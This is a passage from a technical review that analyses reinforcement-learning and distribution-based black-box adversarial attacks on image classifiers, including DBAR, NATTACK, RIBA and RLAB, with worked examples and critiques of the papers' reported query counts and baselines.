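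An attacker could also ignore the bandit structure and use an algorithm for general decision processes. Zanette and Brunskill bounded the regret of one such algorithm, meaning the reward it loses compared with the best policy. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, $T$ steps and episodes of $H$ steps, its regret in a general decision process grows at most like $H\sqrt{SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors. On a contextual bandit, the main term shrinks to $\sqrt{SAT}$, which matches the best possible growth, even though the algorithm isn't told which kind of problem it is solving.

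That guarantee is for long runs, because the bound also contains terms that hardly grow with $T$ but can be very large. With three equally likely pictures, two possible perturbations and ten-step episodes, these terms exceed the main term for roughly the first 20 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. These are worst-case limits for small, finite problems, so they do not predict how an attack on images would perform. But they suggest that an attacker with 20,000 queries should build the structure in from the start. DBAR already does this in part, since its update drops the products across steps and its critic estimates only immediate rewards. Krone and colleagues' criticism that DBAR uses a general algorithm is therefore only partly fair.

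Outside adversarial attacks, people often don't know whether their problem is a bandit or a full Markov decision process. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes a method that starts with a prior probability that the problem is a bandit and chooses between two algorithms at the start of each episode. An attacker who writes the transition rule already knows which kind of problem it is, because the rule is part of the training procedure. The target model is the same under either rule.

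### When one policy can match separate searches

A context-aware attacker with an unrestricted policy can maximize its average over all pictures without doing worse on one picture to do better on another. Suppose the collection contains only a panda and a bus. The policy can be a table with one entry for each picture, and neither entry limits the other. The attacker can therefore choose the best perturbation for each picture, which makes the average as high as possible.

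The same holds for infinitely many inputs under some conditions:

$$\sup_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[r(x, \pi(x))\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\sup_{\eta}\, r(x, \eta)\Big].$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is a single perturbation, and "sup" means the highest value the attacker can reach or approach. The left side is the best average reward of any policy, and the right side is the average of the best rewards for each input. The left side can't be larger, because no policy beats the best perturbation on any input. Showing that it isn't smaller is harder.

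Chancelier, De Lara and Tran (2021), in *Minimization Interchange Theorem on Posets*, restate a theorem by Rockafellar and Wets that gives the equality. Their version minimises a loss, which here is the reward with its sign reversed. It requires the following:

- The set of allowed policies is *decomposable*. The attacker can take any allowed policy, replace it on any group of inputs with any bounded rule, and still have an allowed policy. (The groups and rules must be measurable, which excludes those too irregular to average over.)
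- The loss is a *normal integrand*. For each input, if a series of perturbations approaches a limit, the loss at the limit may be lower than the losses along the way but not higher. The loss must also vary regularly enough from input to input for the averages to make sense.
- At least one allowed policy has an average loss that is not plus infinity.

The set of all measurable policies is decomposable. DBAR's reward needs a small change to meet the condition on the loss, because a perturbation exactly on the boundary between two classes may fail while those just beyond it succeed. Counting the boundary as a success fixes this without changing the best achievable reward, since the attacker could already get arbitrarily close to the boundary from the far side.

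If the two sides are finite, the theorem also shows that a policy is optimal exactly when it picks a best perturbation for almost every input. The two sides may not be finite for DBAR, whose best possible reward for an input is $1/d$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest input with a different label. The average of $1/d$ can be infinite when inputs lie arbitrarily close to a boundary. A policy could then get an infinite average reward from those inputs alone and fail on most of the others. Capping the reward would prevent this.

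DBAR's policy returns a distribution over perturbations, not a single one, but the result still applies. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021) applies the theorem to such distributions to train models that resist attacks. It proves that its set of distributions, one for each input, is decomposable, then moves the maximisation inside the average and solves the problem separately for each data point. (Its printed statement of the theorem requires a loss that is not always zero, which is a misprint for infinity.) *Interchange Rules for Integral Functions* (2023) extends the exchange to certain infinite-dimensional spaces, which could cover perturbations that are continuous functions of time instead of lists of numbers.

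Universal perturbations are not decomposable, because a fixed perturbation that changes for half of the inputs is no longer fixed. Chancelier and colleagues prove a more general test. The exchange works exactly when, for every finite group of allowed policies, the allowed policies can match or come arbitrarily close to the average of an attacker who switches to the best policy in the group for each input. Fixed perturbations fail this test in the earlier example with animals and vehicles, where switching between the two perturbations raised the success rate from 50% to 75%. An attacker who doesn't look at the picture loses those 25 percentage points.

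A context-aware attacker sees each input, so it can do worse than a perfect separate search on each input only if its network can't represent the best policy, training doesn't find the best policy the network can represent, or the policy works less well on new inputs than on its training inputs. Real separate searches are also imperfect. Context-free DBAR failed on 22% of the STL10 images with VGG11, so a trained policy could in principle beat it there.

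The equality also depends on scoring each input separately. If the attacker had to keep the average perturbation size over a stream of pictures below a limit, a large perturbation to one picture would leave less of that allowance for the others, so the attacker could no longer choose each perturbation independently. The choices also depend on each other when a perturbation affects the next state.

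### Three inputs on a line

A one-dimensional model illustrates the possible losses. It assigns a number to class A if the number lies between 0 and 3, and to class B otherwise. The attacker's three equally likely inputs are 1 and 2.5, in class A, and $-0.5$, in class B. To change an input's label, the attacker must move it across 0 or 3.

The table compares separate searches with three simple policies. Every move must be very slightly larger than the number shown. The last row gives the average of DBAR's reward, which is one divided by the size of the move and is negative for a failure.

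| | Separate searches | Move by $-kx$, $k$ just above 1 | Fixed shift of $+0.5$ | Fixed shift of $+2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | $-1$ | $-1$ | $+0.5$ (fails) | $+2$ |
| Input $-0.5$ | $+0.5$ | $+0.5$ | $+0.5$ | $+2$ |
| Input 2.5 | $+0.5$ | $-2.5$ | $+0.5$ | $+2$ |
| Labels changed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Average reward | 1.67 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The policy $-kx$ pushes every number just past 0. This is ideal for 1 and $-0.5$, but it moves 2.5 five times as far as necessary, because 2.5 is only 0.5 from the other boundary. If perturbations were limited to a size of 1.1, this policy would fail on 2.5 and change only two labels.

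The fixed shifts do worse than the separate searches. A shift just above 0.5 changes two of the three labels. A shift just above 2 changes all three, but it is far larger than any shift the separate searches need. DBAR's reward is higher for the smaller shift, even though that shift fails on one input.

A policy with two pieces does as well as the separate searches. It moves numbers below 1.5 by $-x$, to the boundary at 0, and numbers above 1.5 by $3-x$, to the boundary at 3, going slightly past the boundary each time. This is the policy whose existence the theorem guarantees. An attacker restricted to straight-line policies gets less reward however long it trains, because the best moves for $-0.5$, 1 and 2.5 are $+0.5$, $-1$ and $+0.5$, which go down and then up again.

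Most neural networks compute continuous functions, so they can't reproduce the jump at 1.5 either. But a network can change steeply from one piece to the other and fail only on a narrow band of numbers around 1.5. So a flexible enough set of policies can come very close to the best result even if it isn't decomposable.

It is just as easy to construct a policy that is perfect in training but generalises poorly. Suppose the attacker memorises the best move for each of the three training inputs and, for a new number, uses the move for the nearest one. Given 2, it uses the move for 2.5, adds slightly more than 0.5 and ends near 2.5, which is still in class A. Given 1.2, it subtracts slightly more than 1 and ends near 0.2, also in class A.

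### How updates for different inputs conflict

The remaining loss comes from training. The gradient of an average reward is the average of the gradients for the individual inputs, so each update to a shared policy is a compromise among them. The gradients for two inputs conflict when their dot product is negative, which means that a small step along one lowers the reward on the other.

Suppose the attacker in the number example draws the shift for every input from the same bell curve, with standard deviation 1, and trains its mean, starting from 0, to change as many labels as possible. The gradient for the input 1 lowers the mean, which moves that input towards the boundary at 0. The gradients for $-0.5$ and 2.5 raise the mean, and together they are larger, so the mean rises. When it reaches 0.5, the success rate has risen from about 31% to 50% on both of those inputs and dropped from 18%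 to 13% on 1. A context-free attacker would train a separate mean for each input, and the mean for 1 would fall.

This conflict is unavoidable for a fixed shift, but updates can also conflict when a single policy would work on every input. Suppose the attacker trains only the number $k$ in the policy $-kx$, starting from 0, and each input's update pushes its perturbation towards the nearest boundary with equal force. Each input then changes $k$ in proportion to the input's size. The inputs 1 and $-0.5$ push $k$ up by 1 and 0.5 units, while 2.5 pushes it down by 2.5 units. The total is $-1$, so $k$ at first becomes negative, moving away from a value just above 1 that would change all three labels.

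A larger network can reduce such conflicts by using different internal features for different inputs, so that an update for one barely affects the other. A table with a separate entry for every picture would have no conflicts, but what the attacker learned from the panda would be useless for the cat, and a new picture would have no entry. A context-aware attacker needs updates to overlap so that experience with one picture improves the attack on another. Training works well when similar pictures need similar perturbations and the network treats those pictures as similar.

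DBAR's reward makes the conflicts between pictures more uneven because it gives more weight to easy ones. The critic can subtract each picture's average reward, but if an easy picture needs a perturbation only a tenth as large as a hard one does, its rewards still vary about ten times as much, so its updates tend to be larger. When the two pictures require different changes to the network, the easy one usually has more influence. Dividing each picture's rewards by their typical spread would make their influence more equal.

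Huang and colleagues attribute the large perturbations early in context-aware training to such conflicts. This is plausible, because a batch of ten samples in context-aware training can come from ten different pictures. But context-free training also starts with large perturbations, and if both attacks had the same initial settings, those settings alone could explain both. To tell the two explanations apart, they could have computed the update for each picture separately and counted how often pairs of updates had a negative dot product, or trained the same network on one picture and compared how quickly the perturbations shrank.

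## Fitting a search distribution to one input

An attacker with a single input avoids these conflicts because every update is for the same image. The attacker starts with a distribution of random perturbations around the benign input and shifts it, query by query, toward inputs on which the model makes mistakes. Researchers were attacking classifiers this way in 2018, four years before Huang and colleagues named the context-free attack.

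### Moving a distribution instead of an image

Let $f(x+\eta)$ be a loss that the attacker wants to lower, such as the probability of the true label. A black box gives no gradient of $f$, so the attacker lowers its average over a distribution instead:

$$J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \pi_\mu}\big[f(x+\eta)\big], \qquad \pi_\mu = \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre of the cloud and $\sigma$ is its width. The attacker can estimate the gradient of $J$ from queries alone:

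$$\nabla_\mu J = \int f(x+\eta)\, \nabla_\mu \pi_\mu(\eta)\, d\eta = \int f(x+\eta)\, \pi_\mu(\eta)\, \nabla_\mu \log \pi_\mu(\eta)\, d\eta = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\eta)\, \nabla_\mu \log \pi_\mu(\eta)\big].$$

The first step works because $\mu$ appears only in the density, so nobody has to differentiate $f$. The second uses the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the integral back into an average over draws. If each draw is $\eta_i = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is standard normal noise, then $\nabla_\mu \log \pi_\mu(\eta_i) = \varepsilon_i/\sigma$, and $n$ queries give

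$$\nabla_\mu J \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x+\mu+\sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i.$$

Statisticians call this a score-function estimate, where "score" means the term $\nabla \log \pi$, not a classifier's score. It is the same policy-gradient rule, applied to a policy that has no input.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a picture has two pixels and the model gives "panda" a probability of 0.80. Near this picture, the probability falls at a rate of 2 per unit of brightness added to the first pixel and rises at a rate of 1 per unit added to the second. The true gradient is therefore $(-2, 1)$, which the attacker doesn't know.

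The attacker sets $\sigma = 0.01$, draws two noise vectors and tries each one together with its mirror image:

| Noise $\varepsilon$ | "Panda" at $x+\sigma\varepsilon$ | "Panda" at $x-\sigma\varepsilon$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.0,\ 0.5)$ | 0.785 | 0.815 | $-0.030$ |
| $(-0.5,\ 1.5)$ | 0.825 | 0.775 | $+0.050$ |

Multiplying each noise vector by its difference and adding the results gives $(-0.055, 0.060)$. Dividing by $n\sigma = 0.04$ gives a gradient estimate of $(-1.375, 1.5)$. The sizes are off but both signs are right. The attacker then moves each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the probability, so the first pixel goes up, the second goes down, and the probability of "panda" falls to 0.77. The attacker draws the next round of noise vectors around this new image.

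Mirroring the draws cancels the constant 0.80 within each pair. The two unmirrored queries alone would give an estimate of about $(18.6, 81.5)$, with the wrong sign for the first pixel, because the constant is much larger than the small differences the estimate depends on.

### Natural evolution strategies and NATTACK

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked image classifiers with this estimate, which they took from natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising without gradients. Their attack uses 50 queries for each estimate, moves every colour value by a fixed amount according to the estimate's sign, and clips the result to the size limit. They tested it on Inception-v3, a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With a size limit of 0.05, the attack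 made the model give a randomly chosen wrong label to 99.2% of 1,000 images. It took a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 updates. Measuring one gradient by changing one colour value at a time would have taken 536,406 queries.

Ilyas and colleagues use the distribution to estimate the gradient, and their attack produces a single image. In *NATTACK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) make the distribution itself the goal. For each input, they learn a separate distribution within the size limit from which a random draw is likely to fool the model. This is a context-free attack, though they don't call it that. Huang and colleagues cite neither paper. Compared with NATTACK, their context-free attack adds PPO, a learned variance for each colour value, and a reward that needs only labels.

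In NATTACK, the attacker draws from a normal distribution, squashes the result into the valid range of colour values and clips it to the size limit before computing the loss. Before each update, the attacker subtracts the batch's average loss, which removes the constant as mirrored draws do, and divides by the standard deviation. The update changes only the distribution's mean, and Li and colleagues chose its width by trying several values. With 300 queries per update and up to 600 updates, one input can require 180,000 queries.

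They tested the attack against 13 defences that other researchers had recently published. It succeeded on every input for six of them and on more than 90% of inputs for five others. For the other two, it succeeded on 47.9% and 75.3% of inputs. Both of these used adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples.

Li and colleagues argue that NATTACK beats the earlier NES attack because it doesn't rely on estimating the model's gradient, which is unstable when the model isn't smooth. But the NES attack's estimate is also the gradient of a smoothed loss, so the two methods are more alike than this suggests. The paper's ablation suggests more practical causes. Against one defence, the NES attack succeeded on 42.3% of inputs. Clipping before computing the loss instead of after the update raised this to 54.7%, the squashing step raised it to 83.3%, and standardising the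 losses raised it to 90.9%, close to NATTACK's 91.2%.

### A baseline that learns nothing

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is the usual baseline for score-based attacks, but it doesn't fit a distribution. It starts by covering the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour channel in each stripe by the full size limit. It then picks a random square, shifts each colour channel in it to one of the two extremes, and keeps the change if the true label's score falls relative to that of the closest competing label. The squares start at about 5% of the picture and shrink on a fixed schedule.

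With a limit of 0.05, this attack fooled ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet images, using a mean of 73 queries and a median of 11. Against VGG-16, the median was 1, so the stripes alone fooled that network on at least half of the images.

Most of this efficiency comes from designing the attack for convolutional networks, which apply small filters to patches of neighbouring pixels. A square changes more whole patches than any other shape of the same area. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the changed pixels at random, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 339. Starting from random noise instead of stripes raised the median from 11 queries to 26.

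NES and Square Attack are both still in use. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) builds on six existing score-based methods, including these two.

### RIBA: learning a model of the reward

Krone and colleagues' attack, RIBA ("reinforcement learning inspired black-box adversarial attack"), also fits a normal distribution to one image, but replaces the score-function estimate with a critic. Every one-step episode uses the same image, so neither the actor nor the critic needs it as input, and the actor is just a mean and a standard deviation for each colour value.

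A draw $\delta$ from the actor becomes a picture through

$$p(x, \delta) = \mathrm{clip}\big(x + \epsilon \tanh \delta,\; 0,\; 1\big).$$

The function $\tanh$ always lies between $-1$ and 1, so no draw can break the size limit $\epsilon$, and the reward doesn't have to penalise size as DBAR's does. If $C_k$ is the probability that the model gives class $k$ and $y$ is the true label, the reward is

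$$r = \max_{k \neq y} \log C_k\big(p(x,\delta)\big) - \log C_y\big(p(x,\delta)\big),$$

which is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded.

The logarithms help most when the model is very confident. Suppose a perturbation lowers the probability of "panda" from 0.999 to 0.998 and raises that of "bus" from 0.0005 to 0.001. The plain difference between them changes by only 0.0015, while the reward rises by about 0.69. In an ablation on 200 CIFAR-10 images, removing the logarithms raised the average number of queries from 107 to 579.

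One round of the attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker draws one perturbation, queries the target and stops if the label has changed.
2. Otherwise the attacker adds the perturbation and its reward to the replay buffer, a store of past attempts that begins with five random ones.
3. The attacker updates the critic $Q$ 40 times on samples from the buffer, reducing the squared error $(Q(\delta) - r)^2$.
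4. The attacker updates the actor 120 times against the critic, without any queries.

The fourth step lowers the average of $\alpha \log \pi(\delta) - Q(\delta)$, with each draw written as $\delta = \mu + \sigma\xi$ for standard normal noise $\xi$. Because the critic is a small network that the attacker owns, the attacker can compute its gradient with respect to all 3,072 values of $\delta$ and backpropagate it to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, whereas a score-function update gets only one number per draw.

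The gradients come from the critic, though, which can't be an accurate model of the target because it has about 18,400 parameters to fit and half of the CIFAR-10 attacks end within 50 queries. The attack evidently needs only a rough direction.

The term with $\alpha$ rewards the actor for keeping its distribution wide, and the attack adjusts $\alpha$ to hold the width near a target. For 3,072 dimensions, the conventional target corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09 if all dimensions have the same one. Krone and colleagues use a target that corresponds to about 0.24. Switching to the conventional target raised the average number of queries from 107 to 306. The number of actor updates matters much less, since cutting it from 120 to 20 per query raised the average only to 120.

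### How RIBA performs

The CIFAR-10 test used a ResNet-18 and all 9,498 test images that the model classified correctly, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The ImageNet tests used 1,000 images per model and a limit of 0.05. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Target | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
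| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | SimBA | 99.81% | 233 | 116 |
| | Square Attack | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | SimBA | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 |
| | Square Attack | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| | RIBA | 99.2% | 239 | 66 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | SimBA | 80.4% | 1,154 | 690 |
| | Square Attack | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

(SimBA is an older random search that adds or subtracts one fixed pattern at a time.)

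On CIFAR-10, RIBA needs about a quarter fewer queries than Square Attack by either measure. But Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA on this model and dataset, and ran the other attacks with their authors' suggested settings, so tuning may explain some of the lead.

ImageNet is a fairer test, and RIBA doesn't clearly win there. Square Attack is ahead on Inception-v3 in all three columns. Krone and colleagues point out that RIBA does better on the hardest 5% of images, averaging 2,069 queries against Square Attack's 2,779. By the same figures, Square Attack does better on the other 95%, averaging roughly 86 queries against RIBA's 143.

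The pattern reverses on the transformer, where RIBA has the lower median. This suggests that the stripes work less well against a network without convolutional filters. But RIBA's mean is about 50% higher, so it must be slower on a minority of difficult images. This is evidence against the idea that RIBA is generally the better attack for hard cases.

Krone and colleagues also tested RIBA on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, one of the strongest on a public leaderboard. RIBA fooled the classifier on 18 of 100 images, as many as PGD, a standard white-box attack that takes repeated gradient steps. FGSM, another white-box attack, fooled it on 13. With only 100 images, RIBA's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 12% and 27%. They report a mean of 1,117 queries, but only for the successes. If the 82 failures each used the full 10,000, the attack used about 47,000 queries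 per success. They did not run Square Attack on this model, so it is unclear which search works better against adversarial training.

An attacker can send RIBA's perturbations in batches, because none depends on the model's response to the previous one. Batches of eight cut the number of calls to the model from 107 to 24 but raised the total to about 192 queries. Batches of 64 took 13 calls and about 830 queries. Batching would suit an attack on a service that responds slowly but doesn't charge per image. The 50 queries in an NES estimate are also independent of one another, as are the 300 in a NATTACK update, so Krone and colleagues overstate the case when they describe batching for a single image as unique to RIBA.

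### What a distribution offers

A distribution gives the attacker a slope to follow even where small shifts don't change the model's answer. In the earlier example, the number $-0.5$ changes class when it crosses 0. Shifts of 0 and 0.1 both leave the label unchanged. But if the attacker draws shifts from a bell curve with standard deviation 0.25, moving its mean from 0 to 0.1 raises the success rate from 2.3% to 5.5%.

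The distribution can also have fewer dimensions than the image. On ImageNet, both NATTACK and RIBA search over 32 by 32 pixels and enlarge the result, so they fit 3,072 values instead of the 268,203 in a full Inception-v3 image. This limits them to coarse changes.

Once the attacker has a good distribution, drawing new adversarial examples for the same input takes almost no extra computation. Li and colleagues suggest using these draws for adversarial training, which needs many examples. The attacker gets this benefit only by training the distribution until most draws succeed. RIBA stops at the first success, when the next draw may well fail, so it uses the distribution only to search.

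The draws may also transfer better to other models, but this is less certain. DBAR's did, while Li and colleagues found that NATTACK's examples transferred between defended models less well than those of a white-box attack.

The choice of distribution also limits these attacks. They all draw each value of the underlying noise independently, although neighbouring pixels in photographs are closely related. Li and colleagues left better families of distributions to later work, and *AdvFlow* (2020) followed up with normalizing flows, neural networks that reshape simple noise into more complicated patterns.

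### Where the search breaks down

The search is hardest when the attacker sees only labels and has not yet had a success. The initial width of the distribution then largely determines how many draws the first success takes, as DBAR's result on STL10 suggests. In the example with $-0.5$, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a success about once in 6 draws, 0.25 about once in 44, and 0.1 about once in 3.5 million.

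Ilyas and colleagues avoided the problem by starting from a picture that already had the wrong label they wanted, then blending in the original. To replace the missing scores, they added random noise to the current picture 50 times and measured how well the wrong label survived. Each gradient estimate therefore took 2,500 queries instead of 50. Of the 100 attempts, 90% succeeded, and the median attack took 2.7 million queries, over 200 times as many as with scores.

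Score-based attacks rely on accurate scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) alters the probabilities that a model returns so that they point an attacker in a misleading direction, without changing the top label. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and 1,000 queries, this cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%. RIBA's critic would also learn from the misleading probabilities, but Krone and colleagues did not test RIBA against this kind of defence.

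Even with accurate scores, searching in many dimensions is slow. A gradient estimate from 25 random directions in a space of 268,203 dimensions is nearly at right angles to the true gradient, so a small step along it improves the score only about 1% as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient. Javeri and colleagues give a worst-case guarantee for this type of search in which doubling the number of input values requires eight times as many steps. Real attacks do much better than that, partly because they search on a coarse grid.

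The search starts over for each new input. NATTACK took about 30 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 71 for an ImageNet image. Li and colleagues shortened the ImageNet time by training a network to suggest a starting mean, which already shares some information between inputs, while RIBA shares none.

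## Attacks whose actions change the next state

NATTACK and RIBA add every perturbation to the unmodified picture, so a bad one only wastes a query. An attacker can instead keep editing the same picture, so that each edit starts from the result of the last. Early choices then affect later rewards, unlike in the bandit formulations. The same is true when the victim chooses actions based on its inputs, as a game-playing program or a self-driving car does, because one wrong action changes the inputs that follow.

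### Editing a picture step by step

The attack by Domico and colleagues that served as an example earlier, which changes five colour values at a time, is of the first kind. They call that version RL Max Loss, and its transition rule is

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde{x}_t & \text{if } C_y(\tilde{x}_t) < C_y(x_t), \\ x_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tilde{x}_t$ is the picture after the five changes, scaled back if it exceeds the size limit, and $C_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the true label. Each step uses one query to get the scores for $\tilde{x}_t$, and the benign picture uses one more at the start.

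Suppose the attacker has three possible edits to a picture of a panda. These probabilities are invented:

| Edits in the picture | Probability of "panda" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| A | 0.60 |
| B | 0.75 |
| C | 0.80 |
| A and B | 0.65 |
| A and C | 0.50 |
| B and C | 0.30 |

The attacker tries A first because it has the highest immediate reward. A lowers the probability to 0.60, so the rule keeps the edit. The reward is the decrease in the logarithm of that probability, about 0.41. At the second step, the attacker tries B, which would raise the probability to 0.65, so the rule discards it and the reward is zero. At the third step, C lowers the probability to 0.50, for a reward of 0.18. After three steps and four queries, the model still answers "panda", since no other class can have a probability above 0.50.

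Starting with B would have given a reward of only 0.18. But C would then have lowered the probability to 0.30, for a reward of 0.92, and the model would have changed its answer if any other class had a probability above 0.30. This sequence takes three queries. So the edit with the highest immediate reward can be the wrong one to start with, whereas in a bandit problem it is always the right choice.

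The attacker also can't easily recover from starting with A. Undoing it would raise the probability from 0.60 back to 0.90, and the rule rejects any edit that raises the probability.

The size limit also makes early edits important. Domico and colleagues allow a total $\ell_2$ norm of 0.3. A full-strength edit changes five values by 0.05 each, which gives a norm of about 0.11. It takes 36 such changes to reach the limit, or a little over seven edits if they all change different values. After that, every new edit shrinks the earlier ones. Successful attacks on new images take about 250 to 350 queries on average, so most queries probably go to edits that the rule rejects or to rearranging a perturbation already at the limit.

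Square Attack follows much the same rule, but it generates its edits with a fixed procedure, while Domico and colleagues train a policy to propose them.

Their second version, RL Min Norm, has no size limit. It keeps an edit if

$$\ln C_y(x_t) - \ln C_y(\tilde{x}_t) + c\,\big(\|x_t - x_0\|_2 - \|\tilde{x}_t - x_0\|_2\big) > 0,$$

where $x_0$ is the benign picture and $c$ is the weight on size. With $c = 0.01$, which they use for CIFAR-10, an edit that adds 0.11 to the distance only has to lower the probability from 0.900 to just below 0.899. The rule therefore does little to keep perturbations small.

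The paper's first formula for the reward probably contains a misprint. It multiplies the fall in log-probability by $c$ and leaves the distance unweighted, so edit A's reward would be about $0.004 - 0.11$, a penalty for a very useful edit. The paper later describes the reward with $c$ on the distance, which fits its experiments, where success rates and perturbation sizes both fell as $c$ rose.

### How much the agent learns

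In the November 2025 revision of their paper, Domico and colleagues train their agents on 5,000 images from the CIFAR-10 test set and hold back the other 5,000. They also split the test set of SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, into two halves of 13,016 images each. The victim models are ResNet-50, VGG-16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They train each agent with PPO for 1,200 policy updates and repeat the training with three random seeds.

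Training raised the Max Loss agent's success rate by an average of 13.2% on VGG-16, 9.3% on ResNet-50 and 8.7% on the transformer. Domico and colleagues do not say whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The gains for Min Norm were smaller, between 5.1% and 9.7%. The average number of queries per successful Max Loss attack fell by up to 16.9% on SVHN and 11.3% on CIFAR-10.

Before training, the agents already fooled VGG-16 about half the time. After training, the Max Loss agent fooled it on 64% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 59% of the SVHN ones. This puts the average success rate before training at about 48% if the 13.2% gain is in percentage points, or about 54% if it is relative. Most of the attack's success on this model therefore comes from trying edits and keeping those that help, and training adds a modest improvement.

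The next table gives success rates on the held-out images, followed by average queries per success. Max Loss and Square Attack both use perturbations with an average $\ell_2$ norm of 0.30.

| Dataset | Victim | Max Loss | Square Attack | Min Norm | Size for Min Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 59%, 315 | 53%, 335 | 62%, 155 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 64%, 259 | 61%, 350 | 55%, 103 | 0.29 |
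| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/16 | 28%, 332 | 31%, 344 | 17%, 148 | 0.12 |
| SVHN | ResNet-50 | 45%, 285 | 48%, 263 | 53%, 249 | 0.36 |
| SVHN | VGG-16 | 60%, 255 | 48%, 273 | 65%, 186 | 0.42 |
| SVHN | ViT-B/16 | 32%, 344 | 29%, 262 | 18%, 192 | 0.18 |

Domico and colleagues' main result is 17% more successes with 31% fewer queries, from a comparison of Min Norm with Square Attack on SVHN and VGG-16. Min Norm raised the success rate from Square Attack's 48% to 65%, a gain of 17 percentage points, and cut queries from 273 to 186. But its perturbations were 40% larger, which makes the attack easier. With perturbations of equal size, Max Loss leads Square Attack by 12 points and needs about 7% fewer queries.

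That is also the agent's best case. Across all six rows, Max Loss beats Square Attack by an average of three points, winning four and losing two. This lead is small given that the agent first trained on thousands of images, while Square Attack needs no training.

Domico and colleagues also ran HopSkipJump, which succeeded on 12% to 38% of the images. HopSkipJump uses only the target model's labels, while their agent uses its scores, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of learning.

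They note that the success rate at a size limit of zero would be the model's ordinary error rate. This implies that they count as successes the images the model already misclassified, which would account for 2 to 5 percentage points of each agent's rate.

The evidence that the policy works on new images is more convincing. Success rates on the held-out images were within four percentage points of those on the training images in every case, so the agents had not simply memorised attacks. However, they have an easier task than a policy that must produce its perturbation without any queries, because they try hundreds of edits on each new image and can succeed even when their first proposals are poor. Huang and colleagues reported no such held-out test for context-aware DBAR.

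### An agent that can take edits back

*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) describes RLAB, an attack whose agent can undo earlier edits. Krone and colleagues also place RLAB among attacks that first train an agent and later apply it to new pictures.

RLAB divides a picture into small square patches. It measures how much adding distortion to each patch would change the true label's probability, and how much removing existing distortion would, then ranks the patches in a separate list for each action. The agent chooses how many patches to take from the top of each list. It always adds distortion to more patches than it removes distortion from, so the total tends to grow. The cycle repeats until the model gives a wrong answer, and a final cleanup then removes any unnecessary distortion.

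The state contains the two rankings, the model's probabilities and the size of the perturbation over the last four steps. The reward is the shift in probability away from the true label, divided by the change in $\ell_2$ norm, which favors edits that cause large shifts with little distortion. The distortion is usually random noise, but users can substitute blurring, changes in brightness or dead pixels.

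Sarkar and colleagues compare the problem to a board game in which players can take back their moves. A chess program has to search many moves ahead because it can't undo a mistake. They argue that RLAB can avoid this search because its agent can correct a bad edit later.

This is only partly true. In the panda example, an agent that had started with A could get to B and C in one step by adding both and removing A. But that swap would not look worthwhile from RLAB's measurements, which test one change at a time. When A is in the picture, removing it raises the probability of "panda", and so does adding B. The agent would have to learn from experience that such swaps sometimes help.

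The agent also makes fewer decisions than the one trained by Domico and colleagues. It chooses only how many patches to change, and the rankings determine which ones. An attacker who always added the same number of patches might do nearly as well, and comparing that attacker with the agent would show how much the learning contributes.

### What RLAB counts as a query

Sarkar and colleagues report that RLAB fooled a ResNet-50 on every one of 1,000 ImageNet pictures with an average of 178 queries, compared with 401 for Square Attack. On CIFAR-10, RLAB averaged 60 queries. These figures can't include the queries needed to rank the patches.

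A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture has 12,544 patches of 2 by 2 pixels, the size the attack uses. Each query returns only one set of probabilities, so ranking the patches takes 12,544 queries, each with a slightly different picture. That is 70 times the reported average and more than three times the stated maximum of 3,500. A CIFAR-10 picture has 256 patches, so ranking them takes 256 queries, compared with the 60 reported.

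The reported numbers must therefore be steps taken by the agent. An earlier paper on RLAB, *Robustness with Query-efficient Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2023), supports this reading. It uses "steps/queries" as if the two were the same, and its algorithm counts passes through its main loop.

The total number of queries depends on how often the attacker ranks the patches. The 2023 paper describes ranking them at every step, which would take about 2.2 million queries for an average ImageNet picture and 15,000 for a CIFAR-10 one. The printed algorithm ranks them once per picture, before the loop, which would take about 12,700 queries for ImageNet and 316 for CIFAR-10. Even 316 is more than twice the 147 queries that Krone and colleagues measured for Square Attack on CIFAR-10, although they used a different network and norm.

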